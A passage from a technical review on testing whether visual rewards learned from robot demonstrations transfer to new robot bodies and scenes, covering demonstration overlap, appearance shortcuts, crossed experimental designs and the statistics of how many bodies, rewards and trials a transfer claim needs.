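$$g_4 = \frac{3g_3 + g_G}{4} = g_3 + \frac{g_G - g_3}{4}.$$

The goal therefore moves a quarter of the way toward the gripper's average. If the encoder places finished gripper runs near finished stick runs, the two averages are close and including the gripper barely moves the goal. The goal moves further when the encoder handles the gripper badly, because the averages are then far apart. Including the new robot thus has the most influence when transfer is poor, which is when detecting the problem matters most.

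Researchers can measure this directly by computing the goal with and without the new body and training a policy on each version. The encoder doesn't need retraining. Training five gripper policies in parallel took about four hours on the computer that Zakka and colleagues used.

A similar question arises in the mixed-quality study. Mattson and colleagues computed goal embeddings from a separate set of images of known goal states, but they don't say which robot bodies the images show.

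### When the policy has data from the new robot

"Cross-embodiment" can describe experiments that don't require a learned reward to train a new robot without help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023) used the term for an X-MAGICAL experiment in which they trained image features on videos of the three sticks, then used those features to help train a gripper policy.

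Their method learns from videos, without actions or rewards, to predict which scenes are likely to follow when a robot pursues a particular goal. But for the next stage, the researchers supplied 10,000 recorded steps by the gripper, with its actions and the task's ground-truth reward. That is about as many steps as in 90 average gripper demonstrations. The policy learned from these recordings while the image features continued to adapt.

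Of the methods compared, only this one produced features that led to good performance after training on videos of other bodies. A method that estimated the missing actions in the videos did reasonably well with gripper videos but failed completely with stick videos.

The experiment shows that videos of sticks can help a gripper learn from a limited amount of its own data. It used no learned reward, so it doesn't show that a reward learned from sticks can teach a gripper. Readers who see only "cross-embodiment" and "X-MAGICAL" could easily mistake it for a second success of the kind of transfer XIRL demonstrated.

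A test can legitimately use data from the new robot if it measures how much videos of other bodies add to that data. The baseline should then be a policy trained on the same robot data without the videos, which Ghosh and colleagues include. This baseline plays the same role as the starting policy in a fine-tuning test.

### When the new robot helps to choose the model

Suppose a laboratory trains ten encoders on stick videos, uses each one to train a gripper policy, and publishes the best result. None of the encoders learned from gripper videos, but the gripper's results determined which encoder the laboratory kept. AnyviewMeter's held-out camera groups influenced its choice of checkpoints in much the same way.

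Such choices can matter a great deal. Zakka and colleagues found that stopping training early was crucial for LIFS, an alternative to XIRL, because its embeddings otherwise collapsed and became useless. Deciding when to stop is easier with results from the test robot. Ghosh and colleagues tried several values of a setting that controls how far the image features can drift during policy training, and chose one for each method and benchmark. They don't say which results they used to choose. If they used the gripper's final scores, they tuned the method on the same robot they used to test it.

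A stricter procedure holds out bodies at two stages. To test a reward on the gripper, researchers would first set aside everything recorded with it. They would train on two sticks and test on the third, repeating this until each stick had been left out once. They would then use the settings with the best average result to train a final reward on all three sticks, and test it once on the gripper. The chosen settings might suit sticks better than grippers, but an engineer with a newly delivered robot would face the same problem.

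### Which overlap is legitimate?

A reasonable test of transfer has to allow some overlap between demonstrations. A reward learned from sweeping can't be expected to teach a robot to open a drawer. XIRL also needs videos with corresponding stages to align, so if a gripper and a stick never produced similar arrangements of blocks, the reward couldn't transfer between them.

A reasonable rule is that a reward may rely on a feature the demonstrations share if every robot covered by the claim would share it too. Any robot that finishes sweeping leaves three blocks in the zone, so a reward may rely on that arrangement. Not every robot moves all three blocks together or finishes in 50 steps, so if the reward's success depends on either of those features, it supports a claim only about robots that do the same.

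By this rule, the medium stick fairly tests whether a reward works on sticks of intermediate length. That may be all an engineer needs if the new robot is only slightly larger than the old one. The test becomes misleading when researchers use it to support a claim about new bodies in general. Shared starting positions are likewise acceptable if the robot will always start from them.

In another experiment, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a one-legged hopper on demonstrations by a two-legged cheetah, and the reverse, while varying how many numbers the method used to represent the demonstrator's state. With three numbers, both learners lay on the floor and pushed themselves forward. With six or more, they lifted their bodies for longer and moved more like the demonstrator, but they generally covered less distance and their results were less reliable. These results suggest that resembling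 the demonstrator can interfere with the task, although the experiment didn't test a frozen reward, because the training signal kept changing as the policy learned.

### A nearest-neighbor reward as a baseline

Researchers can also measure how far overlap alone would take a robot. A nearest-neighbor reward does this by finding the training frame most similar to the current image and returning that frame's position in its video. If ψ is an image encoder that has never trained on the demonstrations, $v_i^t$ is frame t of video i, and $L_i$ is that video's length, then

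$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{i,t}\,\|\psi(s) - \psi(v_i^t)\|, \qquad r_{\text{NN}}(s) = \frac{t^*}{L_{i^*}}.$$

For instance, if an image of the medium stick most resembles frame 30 of a 60-frame video of the long stick, the reward is 0.5. This reward only looks up similar scenes and learns nothing about sweeping. Zakka and colleagues used nearest neighbors to inspect how well XIRL aligned different videos, but they didn't compare XIRL with a reward of this kind.

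Researchers should put the nearest-neighbor reward through the same retraining test as the learned one, with the same body, algorithm and number of steps. If it trains the medium stick as well as XIRL does, success on that stick requires little more than finding a similar training frame. If it fails on the gripper where XIRL succeeds, XIRL has probably learned something that looking up frames doesn't provide. A failure could also mean that ψ measures similarity poorly, so researchers should try more than one encoder.

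In a simulator, researchers could run a second version that compares only block positions. Because this version ignores the robot's appearance, it would show how much of the result could come from shared block arrangements alone. When a frame from the new robot is far from the nearest training frame, the robot has produced an arrangement unlike any in the demonstrations. Accurate rewards there are much stronger evidence of transfer than accurate rewards on familiar scenes.

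## How can shared appearance pass for transfer?

When Zakka and colleagues test a held-out body in X-MAGICAL, they change only the robot. The floor, the block colors, the overhead view and the position of the pink zone stay the same. A reward may therefore score the new robot correctly only because the image looks like the end of a training video.

Shared appearance could pass for transfer in XIRL because its goal comes from the last frames of the demonstrations, which share a scene as well as a finished task. Zhang and colleagues warn that goals given as images can be sensitive to object appearance and scene layout.

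### Blocks in the zone or pixels in the frame

Consider two rules for scoring an image of the sweeping task:

$$r_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{blocks inside the zone}}{3}, \qquad r_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{\text{block-colored pixels inside region } S}{\text{pixels that three blocks cover}}.$$

S is the fixed part of the image where the zone appears in the training videos. As long as the zone stays there and the blocks keep their colors and sizes, the two rules give almost the same score. They differ only while a block is crossing the zone's edge.

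This is true for any robot that isn't the same color as the blocks, so a laboratory could test its reward on a hundred held-out bodies without learning whether it resembles the task rule or the pixel rule. Changing the scene would distinguish the two. If the blocks were green or the zone were at another wall, the task rule would still work, but the pixel rule could give a finished task a score of zero.

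Whether the pixel rule is a fault depends on the claim. It may be good enough for a robot that always sorts the same parts under a fixed camera. The rule for demonstration overlap also applies to appearance, so a reward may rely on a visual feature if every scene covered by the claim has it.

XIRL's training gives it some protection against relying on shared appearance. Zakka and colleagues randomly cropped the images to between 60% and 100% of their area, usually altered their brightness and colors, and turned some of them gray. The changes varied between videos but were the same for every sampled frame within a video, which makes exact colors and positions less useful for matching frames across videos. But these changes affect the whole image, so the encoder was never trained on blocks that changed in appearance while the floor stayed the same.

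### How far do ordinary image features get?

In the simplest case, any image that broadly resembles a finished scene might earn a high reward. Zakka and colleagues' comparisons with general-purpose image encoders help test this. An encoder trained only on ImageNet has learned nothing about sweeping, so its reward depends on the current image's overall resemblance to a finished scene.

The SimCLR version of such an encoder guided the long stick fairly well but the medium stick poorly. The researchers didn't run that comparison on the short stick or the gripper. They did test another ImageNet encoder on all four bodies, with the goal taken from demonstrations by the same body, and learning was faster with XIRL.

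These results weaken the simplest version of the worry for the harder bodies. They don't rule out a more specific shortcut, because an encoder trained on sweeping videos could learn something like the pixel rule, which there is no reason to expect in a general encoder. The goal classifier comes closer to testing this, since it is trained only to recognize last frames. XIRL did better than the classifier on held-out bodies, but both rewards could still rely on the same scene from training.

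### Crossing the body with the scene

To find out how much a reward depends on the scene, researchers can change the body and the scene separately and then together. Suppose they freeze one reward, train new policies in all four combinations and get these invented success rates:

| | Old scene | New scene |
|---|---|---|
| **Old body** | 90% | 40% |
| **New body** | 80% | 15% |

Switching to the new body lowers performance by 10 percentage points in the old scene and by 25 in the new scene. A laboratory that tested only in the old scene would report the smaller drop and could easily mistake it for the effect of a new body in general.

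The difference between the two costs is called an interaction:

$$(40 - 15) - (90 - 80) = 15 \text{ points}.$$

If the drops in success from changing the body alone and the scene alone added up, the new body would succeed 30% of the time in the new scene, twice the actual rate. One possible explanation is that the reward uses two cues, such as the robot's familiar shape and the blocks' familiar colors. Either cue might be enough to recognize progress, so losing one does limited damage, but losing both leaves the reward with little information to use.

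Percentage points can be misleading near 0% and 100%, so it helps to check the interaction using odds as well. The new body lowers the odds of success from 9 to 4 in the old scene, a factor of 2.25, and from 0.67 to 0.18 in the new scene, a factor of about 3.8. The new body therefore lowers success more in the new scene on either scale. If the old body had succeeded only 5% of the time in the new scene, though, the new body could have lowered success there by at most 5 points, and the problem would not have been visible in the table.

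The new scene may also be harder to learn in, whichever reward is used. Researchers should therefore train a policy on the ground-truth reward for each combination, and compare normalized scores as well as raw success rates.

### Changing the blocks as well as the robot

The main experiment of this kind, in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022), uses the original X-MAGICAL scene, called Standard, and a new one called Diverse. Both randomize the blocks' starting positions. Diverse also gives each block one of four colors, one of six shapes and a random rotation, and scales it by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25. The listed changes don't include the floor, the pink zone or the camera, so the experiment tests whether a reward depends on how the blocks look, but not whether it depends on where the zone is.

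The researchers learned each reward from three bodies in one scene and used it to train the fourth body in the other scene. They compared XIRL, TCN and LIFS with their own method, GraphIRL, which replaces the image with a description of where the objects are. They trained every policy for 500,000 steps, with five random seeds. The policies received exact positions from the simulator, and also the blocks' sizes in Diverse, so a change of color could affect only the reward.

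With rewards learned in Standard and policies trained in Diverse, the long stick succeeded in 99% of attempts with GraphIRL and 56% with XIRL. The gripper succeeded in 58% with GraphIRL and 35% with XIRL. Results for TCN and LIFS appear only in a bar chart, but the researchers report that GraphIRL did significantly better than all three image-based rewards. When Standard and Diverse were swapped, GraphIRL did best on three of the four bodies.

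XIRL's 56% on the long stick is surprisingly low, because this is the easiest body and it had more than six times the 75,000 training steps that Zakka and colleagues gave it. Tao and colleagues report a 100% success rate for XIRL with the long stick in the original scene, although their paper doesn't make clear how XIRL's reward was trained.

As a control, Kumar and colleagues also tested held-out bodies without changing the scene. When they learned the reward and trained the policy in the same scene, whether Standard or Diverse, XIRL did about as well as GraphIRL, and both clearly beat TCN and LIFS. XIRL can therefore handle varied blocks if its training videos contain them. Its poor results in Diverse after training in Standard are probably due to the unfamiliar blocks, not the difficulty of the Diverse scene.

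The experiment covers only half of the crossed design, because all the published X-MAGICAL results are for held-out bodies. They show that XIRL performs much worse when the blocks change and the body is new, but not how much changing the blocks would matter with a familiar body, so we can't calculate the interaction between body and blocks.

### What the object boxes take for granted

GraphIRL first draws a box around each object. It describes the object by the coordinates of two opposite corners of its box and the distances from its center to the centers of the others. Small networks then process each object separately and in pairs. If $o_i$ is the description of object i, the embedding of a frame with m objects is

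$$\psi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi_{\text{agg}}\Big(\phi_{\text{s}}(o_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} \phi_{\text{in}}(o_i, o_j)\Big).$$

Here $\phi_{\text{s}}$ processes a single object, $\phi_{\text{in}}$ processes a pair of objects, and $\phi_{\text{agg}}$ combines the results. Like XIRL, GraphIRL then learns the embedding with temporal cycle-consistency and bases the reward on the distance to the demonstrations' final frames.

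GraphIRL receives the blocks' locations as bounding boxes, while XIRL has to find the blocks in the image. A red square and a yellow square of the same size and position have identical boxes, so GraphIRL's insensitivity to color comes from its input. Both methods use the same learning objective, so GraphIRL's advantage in a changed scene is not evidence of a better objective.

The boxes were also unusually reliable, because Kumar and colleagues calculated them from the simulator's object locations during policy training. A detector working from a camera could miss a block, confuse it with the robot or lose it behind another object. The published success rates therefore measure how well the reward works with almost perfect detection.

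In a second set of experiments, the researchers learned rewards from videos of people and used those rewards to train a simulated xArm, so the whole scene looked different, not just the body. A detector trained on YouTube footage found the hands and objects in the human videos. On a task of pushing a cube to a goal, policies trained with XIRL succeeded in 18.7% of attempts, against 83.2% for GraphIRL. Replacing GraphIRL's pairwise networks with a plain network that received the same boxes gave 61%, compared with 80.4% for the full method after the same 500,000 steps. Most of the improvement over XIRL therefore seems to come from the boxes.

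GraphIRL also exceeded the 51.2% success rate achieved with a hand-written reward based on the cube's distance from the goal. That reward is a harder baseline than the sparse reward XIRL outperformed in X-MAGICAL.

Plots of the rewards suggest that XIRL struggled because it gave low rewards even to successful simulated episodes. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the visual difference between the simulator and the human videos. A finished task in the simulator was still far from the goal embedding because it didn't look like a finished task on a real table.

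Kumar and colleagues repeated the puck-pushing task on which XIRL had earlier succeeded with human videos, but they moved the goal from episode to episode and removed the environment's sparse reward, which they say earlier methods had used alongside the learned one. XIRL then succeeded in only 12.5% of attempts, compared with 45.5% for GraphIRL and 61.3% for a hand-written reward. A fixed goal suits a reward that compares images, because every finished scene has the puck in the same place. However, Kumar and colleagues changed both conditions together, so their experiment doesn't show how much of XIRL's poor result was due to the moving goal.

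The policies learned with these rewards also ran on a real xArm, with 15 trials per task. GraphIRL's policies succeeded in 60% of pushes and 53% of attempts to put a peg in a box, compared with 27% and 6% for XIRL's. The rewards were used only during training in the simulator, so these trials don't test whether GraphIRL can score real images of the arm.

### Controls for appearance

Researchers can test for stand-ins more directly by editing images of the sweeping task and rescoring them. The edits below are easy to make in a simulator.

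| Edit | Reward that follows the task | What a stand-in might do |
|---|---|---|
| Recolor the blocks | Stays the same | Falls |
| Change the floor | Stays the same | Rises or falls |
| Remove the robot and fill in the floor | Stays about the same | Changes if it relied on the robot |
| Remove the blocks from a finished scene | Falls | Stays high if it relied on the robot or background |
| Put the robot in the zone and leave the blocks outside | Stays low | Rises |

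A constant reward would pass every test in which the reward should stay the same, so researchers also need edits that undo the task, which should lower the reward. They should report the two kinds of result separately, and can express a change as a share of the reward's normal range. For instance, if the reward usually rises from −1 to 0 during the task, a drop of 0.1 after recoloring is 10% of that range.

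Masking the robot with a black rectangle creates an image unlike any in the training videos, so the reward may change simply because the image is unfamiliar. Filling the masked area with floor instead avoids most of this problem.

Recoloring is a fair test only if color isn't part of the task. In the cube-stacking experiment by Luo and colleagues, the robot had to stack a bright red cube next to a decoy that was either blue or nearly red. A reward that ignored color, as one based on GraphIRL's boxes would, could do well on a recoloring test but could not tell the correct stack from the wrong one.

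### Recolored objects and new boxes

A limited search found three studies from 2026 that apply controls of this kind to rewards, but none combines these controls with a test on a held-out robot body.

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FLORA, a method that learns rewards from five demonstrations per task. FLORA locates the gripper and the relevant objects, tracks points on them in three dimensions, and passes the points to a short program written by a language model. The researchers then changed the color and scale of the objects in eight simulated tasks. The table gives two rank correlations. One compares rewards with time in successful attempts, and the other compares how the learned reward and the simulator rank successful, partly successful and random attempts.

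| Reward | Time order, original objects | Time order, changed objects | Ranking, original objects | Ranking, changed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORA | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| ReWiND | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

FLORA had the highest correlations throughout, but its ranking also worsened the most when the objects changed. A reward that tracks objects can therefore still do worse on new ones. Part of the drop may come from the change in scale, which alters the distances the program measures.

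The researchers also froze the rewards and trained new policies on a real Franka arm. On the original box, policies trained with either FLORA or ReWiND opened the lid in 20 of 20 trials, although ReWiND's needed more than 20 minutes of training. The researchers then switched to two boxes with different colors, textures and sizes but the same kind of hinge. After 30 minutes of training, FLORA's policies opened them in 18 and 17 of 20 trials, while ReWiND's failed every time.

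The arm learned to open the new boxes with FLORA, so ReWiND's failures are strong evidence that a change of appearance can make a reward fail even when the robot stays the same. In the crossed design, this is the old body in a new scene. Unlike GraphIRL, FLORA had to find the objects with real cameras, although a person or a detector first had to mark them in a reference image.

The search of recent work on moved cameras missed a test in the same study. With the camera turned by nearly 45° and the reward still frozen, new policies opened the original box in 15 of 20 trials with FLORA and 2 of 20 with ReWiND. Retraining tests with a held-out camera therefore exist for at least one robot and a few tasks.

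### Edited videos of successful robots

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-generation model to make paired controls from frames of successful robot videos. Some edits keep the robot's pose but undo progress on the task. They empty the gripper, put the wrong object in it, replace the target, or leave the object in the gripper after the robot should have let go. Other edits preserve task progress but change the background, the color of an irrelevant object or the surrounding clutter, or hide part of the scene.

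The researchers used these edits for training as well as testing. A frame at position i in a video of T frames is labeled with its progress, $g_i = i/(T-1)$. A harmless edit keeps that label, and an edit that undoes the task changes it to $-g_i$. The same image generator made both kinds of edit, so the reward can't treat every edited image as a failure.

The researchers measured visual order consistency, which is similar to value-order correlation. They added up the reward's predicted changes in progress along a video, then calculated the rank correlation between the running totals and the true order of the frames. On videos with harmless edits, the reward scored 0.906 when given only the two moments being compared. An earlier model scored 0.939 on the same test, so training on edited images didn't guarantee better results when the appearance changed. Adding reference frames raised the new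 reward's score to 0.958, but those frames came from the original, unedited video, which wouldn't be available to a robot working in a changed scene.

This measure also doesn't show whether a frame and its harmless edit receive the same score, which is what the pairs are best suited to test. Comparing the scores within each pair would be better.

The researchers trained simulated policies with the frozen rewards on three tasks. Adding edited images to the reward's training data raised average success from 72.2% to 80.6% without the robot's recent history as input, and from 75.1% to 86.8% with it. Each figure comes from a single training run per task. The researchers added both kinds of edit together, so the gain may come entirely from learning about failures rather than from learning to ignore the background.

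### Putting the wrong drawer back

Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment shows how a reward can do well on ordinary accuracy measures while relying on a proxy for the task. On attempts by the starting policy, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against failures that opened the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, barely better than chance. Robometer could hardly distinguish opening the middle drawer, which was the task, from opening another one.

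The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}},$$

where λ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer. Here λ was about 0.17, calculated from the policy's success and failure rates, so the figure for all other failures must have been about 91%. Those easy cases dominate the average. The same thing could happen in a test of a new body if a few images of a robot in the empty zone were mixed with many images of a robot far away from it.

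The researchers then used the control to correct the scores. They re-rendered each simulated attempt with every object the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, and had Robometer score the new images. The robot's movements stayed the same, but the images no longer showed the wrong drawer moving, so opening it didn't look like progress.

Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points. Training on the ordinary Robometer reward raised success by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. On the real Franka arm, the policies trained on these scores opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, down from 24.2%.

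The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can redraw the scene. The policies for the real arm were trained in one. The repair would also penalize useful work in some tasks. For example, if a robot had to move a cup aside to reach the drawer and the instruction didn't mention the cup, putting the cup back in the redrawn scene would erase that progress.

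## How many robots, cameras and runs does a transfer claim need?

Suppose a laboratory has ruled out overlap and shared appearance, and has used its frozen reward to train a policy on one unfamiliar gripper that sweeps successfully in 900 of 1,000 episodes. The laboratory knows that policy's success rate to within about two percentage points, but because it has tried only one unfamiliar gripper, it knows very little about how well the reward would work on another.

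Support for a transfer claim depends on the number of independent samples of the thing the claim is about, which statisticians call the unit of replication. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and how researchers train and test them, applies this to claims about unseen objects, where the number of objects matters rather than the number of trials. Similarly, a claim about new bodies depends on how many bodies the researchers tested, and a claim about new cameras on how many cameras. If a study tests four bodies, extra episodes or seeds make the results for those four more precise but give little evidence about a fifth.

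### Where the variation comes from

Results on the sweeping task vary between episodes because the blocks start in different places. They also vary between policies trained on the same reward, because each policy starts with different random weights and explores differently. Researchers set this randomness with a number called a seed. Two rewards learned from the same videos can also differ, because their networks start from different weights and are trained on the videos in a different order. Results also vary between bodies and between cameras.

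Suppose researchers test b bodies under one camera. For each body they train r rewards, use each reward to train s policies, and run each policy for e episodes. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{b} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{br} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{brs} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{brse},$$

where the four σ's are the standard deviations between bodies, reward-training runs, policy seeds and episodes. More episodes shrink only the last term, while more bodies shrink all four. Sampling c cameras would add a term for them, σ_C²/c.

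The next table uses invented standard deviations of 15 percentage points between bodies, 10 between rewards, 8 between policy seeds and 45 between episodes. The episode value is large because each episode either succeeds or fails.

| Bodies | Rewards per body | Policies per reward | Episodes per policy | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 50 | 9.3 points |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 9.2 points |
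| 10 | 1 | 2 | 50 | 6.1 points |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 50 | 5.7 points |

Running ten times as many episodes barely helps. Spreading the same 20 policies over ten bodies cuts the error by about a third.

### What the studies sampled

The table below counts what several of the main studies sampled. "Apparently" marks a number that a paper implies but doesn't state.

| Study | New bodies or cameras | Rewards trained per condition | Policies per reward | Tests |
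|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zakka and colleagues, X-MAGICAL | 4 bodies | Apparently 1 | 5 | 50 episodes per evaluation |
| Mattson and colleagues | 1 body | Apparently 1 | 5 | 50 episodes per evaluation |
| McKinney and colleagues, HalfCheetah | None | 10 | 5 | Return during training |
| *Robometer*, ranking test | 3 bodies | Apparently 1 | None | 207 listed recordings |
| Lee and colleagues, WidowX | No new body | 1 | Apparently 1 per task | 20 trials per task |
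| Tu and colleagues, simulation | 12 cameras | 1 per task | None | 120 recordings per task |

None of these studies tests several independently trained rewards on several new bodies. McKinney and colleagues come closest to measuring how much rewards vary, but they never change the body.

Their 50 policies per setting are also not 50 independent tests of the reward-learning method, because each group of five shares a reward. If differences between rewards account for a share ρ of the total variance, the 50 policies are worth

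$$\frac{50}{1 + 4\rho}$$

independent ones. That is 50 if all the rewards are equally good, about 17 if ρ is one half, and only 10 if the reward determines everything.

AnyviewMeter's confidence intervals come only from resampling the test attempts, so they don't account for how results would vary with other cameras. Resampling the cameras as well would help, although each of the three groups of new cameras contains only four.

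Confidence intervals in robotics often account only for variation between episodes. In *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* (2026), each success rate comes from 300 trials, with seeds that vary starting conditions such as the object's position. A success rate near 50% therefore has a margin of error of under six percentage points, but this margin doesn't account for how much the rate would vary on new robots.

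### What XIRL's five seeds cover

The XIRL paper doesn't state whether each of its five seeds had its own encoder. If all five policies shared one encoder, the result for each held-out body comes from a single learned reward.

Zakka and colleagues write that they train "an encoder" for each held-out body, which suggests that the seeds shared one. The running times also suggest this. Training an encoder took 25 to 30 minutes, and a single-seed run on the long stick took 27 minutes in total, too short to include both an encoder and 75,000 steps of policy training. The researchers must therefore have timed the encoder separately. They could still have trained five encoders, and the released code may show whether they did. Mattson and colleagues state more clearly that their own five seeds account for randomness in learning a policy.

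XIRL's bands of half a standard deviation are also much narrower than a 95% confidence interval. With five seeds, the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by √5, or about 0.45 standard deviations. The interval would extend about 1.24 standard deviations on each side, roughly two and a half times as far as the bands.

Training a separate encoder for each policy would have taken little extra time. For the gripper, four more encoders would add about two hours to the four hours needed to train five policies in parallel. The five policies would then test five rewards instead of one. With only one policy per reward, though, a bad result could come from either the reward or the policy's training. Training two policies on each reward would distinguish these two causes.

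### Comparing two results from 20 trials

On the WidowX arm, the policy trained with RoboReward moved the toy monkey in 10 of 20 trials, and the policy trained with human labels did so in 15 of 20. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in such rates, has the endpoints

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

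where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 successes, this gives 30% to 70%. For 15, it gives 53% to 89%.

These intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't settle whether the policies differ. For the true rates to be equal, one policy must have been unlucky, the other lucky, or both. It is unlikely that both results missed by their full margins in opposite directions, so the margin on the difference is smaller than the two margins added together. A direct comparison combines them as the sides of a right triangle. If $p_1$ is the higher rate, with lower limit $l_1$, and $p_2$ is the lower rate, with upper limit $u_2$, the lower limit of the difference is

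$$(p_1 - p_2) - \sqrt{(p_1 - l_1)^2 + (u_2 - p_2)^2}.$$

The lower limit here is 0.25 − 0.30, or about −5 points, and the matching formula for the upper limit gives 49 points. The human labels may therefore have produced a much better policy or a slightly worse one. Fisher's exact test is also inconclusive, since two equally good policies would produce a split at least this uneven about 19% of the time.

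With 17 successes instead of 15, the human-label interval would be 64% to 95%, which still overlaps RoboReward's. But the interval for the difference would be 6 to 57 percentage points, all above zero, so the data would favor the human labels.

RoboReward's improvement over the starting policy is much clearer. The starting policy succeeded once in 20 trials, and the interval for the difference in success rates is 18 to 65 percentage points.

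All these intervals treat the trained policies as fixed. Training again with the same reward might give a policy with a different success rate, and 20 more trials of the old policy wouldn't reveal this. *NoTVLA* (2025), a paper on adapting robot policies, is unusually explicit about this limit, describing its rates as estimates for a single checkpoint and treating its 20-trial results on real robots as sanity checks.

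Smaller differences take far more trials to detect. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. By the same calculation, distinguishing 50% from 75% takes about 58. The survey adds that trials may not be independent if they share a setup or an operator, in which case these numbers are too low.

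### How an average can hide a failure

Suppose two rewards each train a policy for all four X-MAGICAL bodies, with 50 test episodes per body. The results are invented:

| Body | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 96% | 76% |
| Medium stick | 92% | 70% |
| Short stick | 88% | 68% |
| Gripper | 0% | 62% |
| **Average** | **69%** | **69%** |

The two rewards have the same average success rate, but reward A is useless on a gripper. Pooling the 200 episodes gives both rewards the same 95% interval, 62% to 75%, which contains none of reward A's four success rates. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a study of robot policies with memory, similarly pools episodes from different tasks, but warns that the resulting uncertainty doesn't reflect variation across tasks.

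More robust averages can make the problem worse. *Physical AI* recommends confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, following *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a well-known guide to reporting results from a few training runs. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. This is sensible for seeds, where one odd run can distort the average, but across these four bodies it would drop the gripper and give reward A a score of 90% and reward B 69%.

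Researchers should publish the result for every body, identify the worst one, and say how many independent rewards they trained. The worst result is partly bad luck. If a reward's true success rate were 70% on each of ten bodies, and each body had ten trials, there would be an 80% chance of at least one body scoring 5 out of 10 or lower. New trials on the worst body would show whether the reward really works less well on it.

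### How many bodies are enough?

To claim that a reward works on one particular gripper, researchers need to test only that gripper, though they should train several rewards and policies. To claim that it works on new grippers in general, they need to test a sample of grippers.

Imagine that the reward fails on a fraction q of all the bodies the claim covers. If researchers pick b bodies at random, the chance that the reward works on every one is (1 − q)^b. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that b successes in a row leave plausible:

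$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/b}.$$

| Bodies tested, all successful | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |

So four successes out of four don't rule out a reward that fails on half of all bodies. The same calculation applies to cameras. It understates the uncertainty because it assumes that we know for certain whether the reward works on each body tested, and that those bodies are a random sample. Researchers usually test the robots they own, and X-MAGICAL's three stick-shaped bodies are closely related.

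### When robots are expensive

An ordinary laboratory cannot buy 29 robot arms, but it can mount different grippers on one arm. Tests on that arm support a claim about new grippers but not about new arms. A simulator can generate more varied bodies, and the laboratory can then check a few of them with real robots.

The trials can then be divided among many grippers, with only a few on each. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automatically generating robot policies, lists the Wilson interval for every possible result from ten trials. The interval is 0% to 28% for zero successes and 72% to 100% for ten. Ten trials on each of ten grippers are therefore enough to spot a complete failure on any one of them, which 100 trials on a single gripper could easily miss.

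Ten trials per gripper are not enough to rank the grippers. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points for ten trials when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 trials per task to draw conclusions about individual tasks. A laboratory could start with ten trials per gripper and save its remaining trials for the grippers with the worst results.

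Better test procedures can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that 57 matched pairs of trials, in which both policies start from the same block positions, can detect a 20-point difference. With sequential tests, researchers can check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough, using thresholds that account for the repeated checking. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends these tests to scores with more detail than success or failure, such as the share of blocks delivered. In one comparison cited by *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, establishing a gap took 80 success-or-failure trials but only 18 trials with a continuous score.

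These methods reduce the number of trials needed to test existing policies. Training a policy for each new gripper may take much more work than testing it, so when resources are limited, training one policy on each of five grippers gives better evidence about new grippers than training five policies on the same gripper.

Extra cameras add little work when the reward only scores recordings, because ten cameras can film the same attempt. If each camera needs its own trained policy, researchers can test a balanced selection of gripper and camera pairs. Six grippers and six cameras make 36 pairs, but 12 are enough to test every gripper with two cameras and every camera with two grippers. Testing 12 pairs shows roughly how much results vary by gripper and by camera, but it could miss a gripper that fails only with one particular camera if that pair is among the 24 left untested.
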